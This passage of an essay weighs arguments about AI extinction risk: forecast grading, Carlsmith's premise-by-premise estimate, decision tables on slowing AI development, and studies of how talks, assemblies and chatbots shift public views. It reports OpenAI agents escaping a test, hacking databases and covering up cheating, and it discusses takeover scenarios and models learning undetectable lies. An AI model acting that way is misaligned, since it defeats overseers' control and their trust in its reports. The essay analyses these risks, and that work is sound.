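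The average understates the importance of that low score, because AI becomes superintelligent so quickly in the story by taking over AI research. When the AI Futures Project wrote the story, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up that research. It said in a reply to a reader that its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for the start of that year. Revenue grew faster than the story predicted, but a company can earn a lot of money from AI that does little to help build better AI.

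The scenario also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power by mid-2026, which the authors say apparently hasn't happened. In the takeover ending, OpenBrain's overseers see signs of danger but continue because they fear China. A weaker Chinese effort would make that decision less likely, though companies could also race one another.

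A score for how well *AI 2027* predicted the pace of AI progress cannot test the scenario's most important step. The two endings diverge late in 2027, after every event graded so far, so a perfect score would support the ending in which humanity survives as much as the one in which it doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmarks and revenue are graded carefully, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

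Even the capability scores are open to interpretation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. This is one of the main differences between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, whose criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares also depended on what counts as evidence.

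The forecasters' current dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed it down, the dates would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### Checking the optimists

Amodei's essay is harder to check against events. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and no outcome would contradict that. His medical forecast starts when powerful AI arrives, so if the AI takes longer, the forecast's deadline moves back too.

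Anthropic later made a firmer prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of around 6%, using its own, more exact definition of powerful AI. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction but asks for a more precise one, with milestones people could check along the way. *AI 2027* has such milestones, so its team could grade its predictions in early 2026. The 6% is also a forecast, so it can't be used to measure how accurate the optimists were.

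Other checks cover claims that powerful AI would arrive soon. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this claim "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a two-year scorecard for a 2024 forecast of the same name. It lists the prediction that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 as "open" and says that AI revenue is behind the forecast.

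These results count against some optimists and against the early dates in extinction scenarios. They don't show whether powerful AI would be good for people. To check Amodei's central claim, someone would have to record how many new drugs succeed in human trials, how long approval takes and how many patients get them, then compare those figures with figures from before AI. A rise in AI-designed molecules wouldn't be enough, because the doubt is about what happens after a molecule is designed.

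### Six premises and a product

A reader can estimate the probability of each step in a scenario and multiply the probabilities, rather than judge the whole scenario at once. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this for the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

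The last two columns of the table belong to invented readers who each change two of his figures.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Worried reader | Calmer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | **95%** | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
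| It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that has the tendency but still looks attractive to use | 40% | **70%** | **20%** |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | **20%** |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
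| **Product** | **5.1%** | **13.1%** | **1.3%** |

The worried reader has seen AI improve faster than expected since 2021 and thinks alignment is proving difficult. The calmer reader thinks training will remove most power-seeking and that governments would react to $1 trillion of damage before things got worse. They agree on three of the six premises, but the worried reader's risk estimate is ten times the calmer reader's. By comparing their figures, they can also see which premises to argue about.

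Carlsmith's own answer was unstable too. When he used his low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that raised it to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell from the note which of them had changed.

A complicated estimate can also depend almost entirely on one input. Another comment on the grading post quotes Scott Alexander's review of a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She did well at predicting the growth in AI spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%, and that error was enough to make the whole forecast inaccurate.

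The premises are more useful if researchers can look for evidence about them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. A test could support or undermine that claim long before 2070.

### Too many steps, or too few

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can make the estimated risk artificially low. People hesitate to call anything more than 90% certain. If they give every premise 90%, an argument with six premises comes out at 53%, one with ten at 35% and one with 20 at 12%. Splitting the same argument into more premises therefore lowers the estimate even though the risk hasn't changed. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

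It is also hard to estimate a premise's probability while assuming that the earlier premises are true. Anyone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to assume that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage and that alignment has turned out to be very difficult. Total loss of control should look much more likely in that world than it does today. Someone who relies on how likely it seems today will get too low a result when they multiply the probabilities together.

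Carlsmith points out that catastrophe could also happen if some premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against one another.

The opposite objection is that a story with few steps leaves its weak ones unstated. "We will build superintelligence, and it will kill us" seems to have two steps, but the second half contains Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. "AI will cure cancer" leaves out the trials, the factories and the price. A reader who judges such a sentence as a whole can fall for the conjunction fallacy, because a smooth story makes it easy to forget how much has to go right, or wrong.

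Carlsmith tried to guard against both errors by redoing the estimate with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. As he admits, this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better check would have different people estimate the long and short versions without seeing each other's answers. If the long version gave much lower results, splitting the argument into more premises would be at least part of the reason.

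He also doubted his argument because visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues selected for their concern about AI. He thanks Hubinger, Soares and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments, so their later warnings and his estimate do not independently confirm each other.

### Dangers that are closer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official view. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led it with the backing of some 30 governments. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. That range includes the early part of *AI 2027* and a future in which AI stalls.

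The report came out in February, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents escaped a test, which is far from humanity losing control of AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. But it accepts that they violated instructions, hacked into databases and covered up their cheating, and it argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. More generally, it recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers.

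In November 2026 WIRED asked ten experts about the dangers of AI, and most of their answers concerned things that could happen soon. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary, describes six of the answers. Heidy Khlaaf fears that companies will put unreliable models into nuclear operations. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, worries about people using AI to develop pathogens. Sayash Kapoor thinks AI may give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders. Natalie Foster, who works on economic security, is concerned about new jobs that lack the protections of the old ones. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, is concerned that students will stop solving problems for themselves. Bengio warns about the concentration of power and wants development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

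Claims about these dangers are easier to test. An inspector can check whether a nuclear plant uses a language model, and a university can compare this year's exam results with earlier years'. Some of these dangers are also steps in the extinction scenarios. In Guerra's example, a person uses the same weapon, a pathogen, as the AI in Larsen's scenario, so better detection of outbreaks would help against both.

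A list of nearer dangers doesn't show that the risk of extinction is unreal. WIRED chose its ten experts, and a different ten might have talked about extinction. Ananya Karanam of University College London, who read thousands of AI researchers' answers about their concerns, reports that existential risk didn't make the top ten. But someone who worries most about fraud may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, recommends keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving priority to risks that engineers can already measure and reduce. In her review of 383 papers on AI safety, a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. Those figures show where researchers can make progress, but they are weak evidence of which danger is greatest.

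### From a probability to a decision

People who agree on the probability of a worst case can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a government must either let AI development continue at its current speed or slow it down. The danger is "real" if continuing would lead to catastrophe. The losses in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
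|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 400 | 20 |

Slowing down still costs 400 if the danger is real, because it might not work. It costs 20 if the danger isn't real, because people get new medicines and other benefits later. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected losses are

Continue: 1,000p

Slow down: 400p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 380p

The two expected losses are equal when 620p = 20, so p is about 3.2%. Above that, slowing down has the lower expected loss. Now suppose the loss from delay is 300 instead of 20, perhaps because AI would have brought the cures that Amodei describes. The expected loss from slowing down becomes 300 + 100p, and the threshold rises to about 33%.

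| Probability that the danger is real | Continue | Slow down, delay costs 20 | Slow down, delay costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 23.8 | 301 |
| 5% | 50 | 39 | 305 |
| 10% | 100 | 58 | 310 |
| 50% | 500 | 210 | 350 |

At 5%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate, the better choice depends on how much is lost by delaying, but at 50% it doesn't, at least with these losses. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave a range of 1% to 40%, which includes both thresholds.

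The harm from delay depends partly on facts, such as how many cures AI would bring and how soon, and partly on a value judgement. Someone who counts only people alive today might accept the table as it stands. Someone who also counts all the generations that extinction would prevent might multiply both losses in the "real" column by a thousand. With delay at 20, that lowers the threshold from 3.2% to about one in 30,000, without any new evidence about AI.

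People may also use a rule other than minimizing expected loss. At 1%, with the original losses, continuing has an expected loss of 10, compared with 23.8 for slowing down. But a cautious government might choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, and would then slow down, because the worst loss would be 400 instead of 1,000. This rule ignores probability, so the choice is the same at one in a billion as at 50%, which is why few people would apply it to every danger they can imagine.

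### For and against precaution

The case for acting early is that proof of the danger might arrive only with the catastrophe, a point Irving (2026) makes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. People can speed up again after an unnecessary slowdown but cannot undo extinction. A reader who thinks Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction is ten times too high could still accept the point about timing.

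Smaller accidents may warn us first. Carlsmith calls these warning shots, and his examples include AI systems that break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. He expects them to help but gives reasons not to rely on them. Developers might correct the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place, so a model they punish for lying learns to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the danger remains. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings, much as the world is still arguing about emissions even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

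The main argument against precaution is that slowing down has a worst case too. A pandemic that AI could have helped stop might kill millions during the delay, or a less careful developer might take the lead. If the worst outcome of slowing down is also a loss of 1,000, the two choices tie under the cautious government's rule. Carlsmith's historical example of caution that may have done harm is nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after several nuclear accidents. He thinks the reduction was plausibly bad overall.

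Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-loss reasoning for some disasters. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2019 report that warned a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of preparing at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments mostly didn't pay, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should have. They reject the same reasoning for extinction by AI. Pandemics have happened before, so analysts have some basis for estimating their probability and the losses, while the figures for AI rest on personal judgement.

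That is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold, but a weaker reason to continue at full speed, because a government that continues is also guessing that the danger is small or that delay would do a lot of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their cause. Stronger cyber defences and better pandemic preparation would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that neither would stop a superintelligence, so the disagreement again depends on how powerful AI can become.

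"Slowing down" can also mean anything from outside audits to a ban lasting decades, and each measure needs its own row in the table. Suppose an audit requirement causes a loss of 1 if the danger isn't real, and reduces the loss only from 1,000 to 950 if it is. The requirement is worth having if the probability that the danger is real is above about 2%. Someone who thinks that probability is 5% could therefore support the audits and oppose a ban that causes a loss of 300.

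## What hearing the arguments does to newcomers' judgement

Most newcomers hear about AI risk from a headline, a talk, a friend or a chatbot. Few will multiply the probabilities of six premises or tabulate the losses from a slowdown. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, then says 40% after a lecture. The lecture has persuaded him, but the change doesn't show whether his judgement has improved. The same would be true if his estimate had fallen to 2%.

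### What better judgement would look like

Nobody knows the true probability, so researchers can't mark Ben's answer right or wrong, but they can look at how he got from one number to the other. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes good reasoning as including "evaluating competing claims" and "updating beliefs when warranted". Better judgement of this kind should be visible in the data in at least four ways.

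| Sign of better judgement | What researchers could do | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling strong arguments from weak ones | Give some people a good argument and others an irrelevant one | Both arguments move people equally |
| Responding sensibly to both sides | Vary which side people hear first | People agree with whoever spoke last |
| Knowing more | Test people on the facts and arguments before and after | Opinions change but scores don't |
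| Confidence that tracks knowledge | Compare people's confidence with their scores | Confidence rises and scores stay the same |

None of these signs depends on whether Ben becomes more or less worried, and his judgement might improve even if his level of worry stays the same. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which brings samples of the public together to discuss policy, counts opinions as considered judgements even if they don't change after discussion.

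### An argument about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young came close to testing the first sign. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 4 September 2024), they describe four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling the argument was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. The control argument said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but the pollsters introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

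In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If the 20% and 15% figures are exact, 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that the arguments made people more worried.

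The music argument, which was the control, ranked third most compelling. Grace and Young call this a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. But all eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3, and only about 45 people would have read each one, so another poll could easily have produced a different order. People may also have been rating whether the claim itself was convincing, and the claim that AI will contribute to music is quite convincing. The control ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates of doom, close to where a control should rank. People's estimates may therefore reflect better judgement than their ratings.

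The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners often use it. A reader of the post suggested that this may be because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median estimate in the poll was 11%. Someone who starts at 11% and counts agreement among experts as evidence has a good reason to lower their estimate after seeing the 5% figure.

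The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes one such argument, that people who get much more power through AI may choose a future most others would consider catastrophic. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, were less effective at raising estimates.

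Seeing counterarguments made a bigger difference than any of this. In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument. The argument about powerful people, for example, came with the replies that human values might be reasonably similar and that the argument applies to anything that empowers people. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it.

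One reader of the post called this reversal embarrassing for humanity, but it needn't be. Someone who had already heard the argument, perhaps in a film, and had never heard the counterargument would be right to lower their estimate after reading it. However, people who follow the last thing they read would give the same results, because everyone saw the argument first and the counterargument second. The same reader suggested adding an answer to each counterargument. If estimates then rose by as much as they had fallen, that would suggest people were following whatever they read last.

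The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who chose from buttons started with much lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. Slider users changed their answers most often in both directions, though some may just have failed to put the slider in the same place twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

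### An hour at Harvard

A longer explanation might improve people's judgement more than a paragraph on a screen does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, breaks down the results by how much people had already heard about the subject.

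| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The whole group's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

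Good judgement could produce the pattern in the table. An argument gives more new information to someone who has never heard it, so newcomers should change their views most and experts least. The experts Field studied barely changed theirs after reading a short warning. But newcomers would also change their views most if they had fewer objections ready and went along with a good speaker. All the groups gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards the people who knew least about the subject tended to be the most worried.

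Newcomers also gained the most confidence. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.30 on average and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares think this shows people updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It may, but people swept along by a speaker would also feel surer. The survey didn't test what people had learned, so we don't know whether newcomers' confidence rose faster than their knowledge, as it can when people read simplified texts about science.

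The study has other limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. Attendees chose to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards. There was no control group, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers without hearing the talk. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. Attendees described their earlier familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed their idea of how much they had known. The expert row covers ten people, two of whom changed their answers.

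Repeating the event with a sceptic as the speaker would help. If newcomers' worry then fell about as much as it rose at Harvard, and they became just as confident, the Harvard talk would look more like persuasion.

### Days of discussion

Newcomers at a different kind of event moved the other way. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports the results of a forum on generative AI held in several countries and sponsored by Meta, which makes AI models. Participants met by video in 166 small groups, and each country had a separate control group. The participants came out with a more positive view of AI's impact, and the change was especially noticeable among those who had been unfamiliar with AI.

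The forum was mostly about how chatbots should behave, and the Harvard talk was about extinction, so both groups of newcomers could have been right to change their views as they did. Someone can learn that chatbots are more useful than they thought and that superintelligence is more dangerous. Still, in both cases the people who knew least changed their views most, and in a direction that suited an organiser or speaker.

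A citizens' assembly gives people much more time. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 residents met for four days in November 2025. They heard a lecture on how AI works and the data, computing power and energy it needs, talked to two members of parliament, and questioned experts. They then agreed on five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for work made by humans.

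In the exit survey, participants reported a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start. The final report gives no scores for what they had learned. Participants rated the EPFL centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that the organisers treated them fairly. But it is hard for newcomers to notice what a speaker has left out, and the main lecturer, Marcel Salathé, came from the centre that organised the event.

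None of the 20 proposals is about extinction or losing control of AI. In the survey from which the organisers recruited the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the preamble to their report, the participants did ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They may have judged other issues more urgent, or four days of talks about data, jobs and regulation may have led them to focus on those topics.

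Deliberative polls are better suited to finding out what people learn. Organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) note in *DeliberationBench* that participants in earlier deliberative polls learned a measurable amount and sometimes became less polarised. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 254 participants and a control group of 340. The same design would work for catastrophic risk.

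*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear. That is a sensible use of non-specialists' time, because forty residents can decide how sure they would want to be that a superintelligence wouldn't escape its safeguards before anyone built one, even though they can't find out in four days whether it would.

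### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. If they are right, hearing arguments about extinction could worsen people's judgement by making them forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic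 but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for present harm rose too, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

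This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

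The experiments couldn't test effects on newspapers, parliaments or research budgets. Survey respondents can give every danger the highest rating, but a front page has room for only a few stories and a committee has time for only a few hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

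Researchers could count news stories, bills and grants on each subject before and after a prominent warning, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but they would still have to show that the warning caused any change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the surge in AI investment and the growing fear of AI.

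In the experiments, people became more worried about catastrophe after reading a few headlines and introductions, which gave them little argument to weigh. They may reasonably have taken the headlines as a sign that serious people were concerned.

### Which warnings work

Campaigners run experiments to find out what will make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

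The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method gives only relative scores, so a message can come last and still influence people. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack may have made losing control of AI feel less abstract.

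Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, and they are open about their aim. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, and recommend talking about jobs and children because that could build support for rules that would reduce other dangers too. They base this partly on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that vivid stories can make a rare harm seem common, and they recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be".

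A message can therefore do best in this kind of test by making people's judgement worse. The message may still be true, and a true story about a chatbot harming a child is evidence that such harm happens. But a campaign that picks stories because they are vivid gives newcomers a poor idea of which dangers are most likely.

### Chatbots that explain and chatbots that persuade

Newcomers can now ask an AI about these arguments directly. For Tom's Guide's *I had ChatGPT explain the 7 main arguments AI doomers make*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to challenge each argument. ChatGPT said a superintelligence wouldn't automatically have the power to make humans powerless, since a takeover would also require computing resources, money and ways to act in the physical world. It added that the argument shows a plausible danger but not a likely one. On the claim that an AI might pretend to be safe, it said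 that experiments have not shown a persistent plan to overthrow anyone, but that people shouldn't trust a model's assurances about itself.

The answers are reasonable, and the writer said he came away with a deeper understanding. But he asked ChatGPT to rebut only one side. If he had also asked it to attack the sceptics' seven best arguments, he might have found those just as easy to answer. ChatGPT is also made by OpenAI, which has an interest in the dispute. He ended up sympathising with both sides, which could be the result of weighing the arguments or of reading seven polite replies.

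Chatbots that are not set up to win an argument may influence people in a fairly healthy way. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six language models, while a control group talked to the models about travel. About half of the proposals concerned AI chatbots. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and roughly 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions.

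It is encouraging that the chats moved opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls, where people had briefing papers and could talk to experts and each other. But the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't mean people reasoned in the same way. Opinions converged slightly in the polls but spread out slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than in the control group.

Chatbots are much more persuasive when told to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. On British policy questions, the models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters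 did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

The models seem to win mainly by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When a model had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

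Whether the claims were true made little difference to how people responded. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

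This is close to the worst result in the table of signs, because people felt they had learned something whether or not what they were told was true. The conversations were about British policy and a charity, so a warning about AI might have a different effect. But non-specialists would probably find a false claim about how training shapes a model's goals even harder to spot. ChatGPT's reply to the Tom's Guide writer was that audiences can resist manipulation, but people in these experiments mostly couldn't tell when they needed to resist it.

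When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to settle anyone's view of AI for good, though someone who talks to a chatbot every day may keep renewing the effect.

Chatbots can persuade people of false conclusions as well as true ones. Researchers have used them to talk people out of conspiracy theories, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots talked people into them. Warning people may help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants read a short warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and the warning gave them some protection. But people who resist every argument judge no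 better than people who accept every argument, so a warning improves judgement only if it makes people resist bad arguments more than good ones.

People worried about AI have already built chatbots for their cause. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, describes one that finds out what a user is missing and supplies arguments that AI could kill everyone. He contrasts it with an AI safety wiki's chatbot, whose makers care more about linking to sources than about persuading. He reports 24 user ratings, which seem to measure persuasion, since one of the zeros came from someone who was already convinced.

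The wiki's approach is safer for a newcomer because a link to a source lets them check a claim without having to trust the chatbot. For citizens' assemblies, DemocracyNext similarly recommends using AI to turn dense briefing papers into podcasts and videos, but warns against letting it weigh competing views on people's behalf. By that standard, someone could reasonably ask a chatbot to explain instrumental convergence or to find the best reply to it, but should be wary of asking it who is right.

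### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured whether hearing the arguments about AI catastrophe improves newcomers' judgement. AI Impacts compared good arguments with an irrelevant one but didn't test knowledge, and the Harvard survey measured confidence with nothing to compare it to.

An experiment to measure how hearing the arguments affects newcomers' judgement would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to hear the case for alarm and then the case for calm, or the reverse. Some would hear a version of one case that contained a serious mistake. Everyone would take a knowledge test before and after and say how confident they were. A control group would answer the same questions after hearing about something else. If the newcomers judged well, the order of the cases would make little difference, the flawed version would persuade fewer people, and the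 most confident people would have the best scores.

The hardest part would be writing a test that both sides considered fair. One solution is to have newcomers explain each side's best argument in their own words and have people from that side mark the answers. The sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project understood each other's arguments fairly well after eight weeks, but nobody knows how well a newcomer can understand them in an hour.
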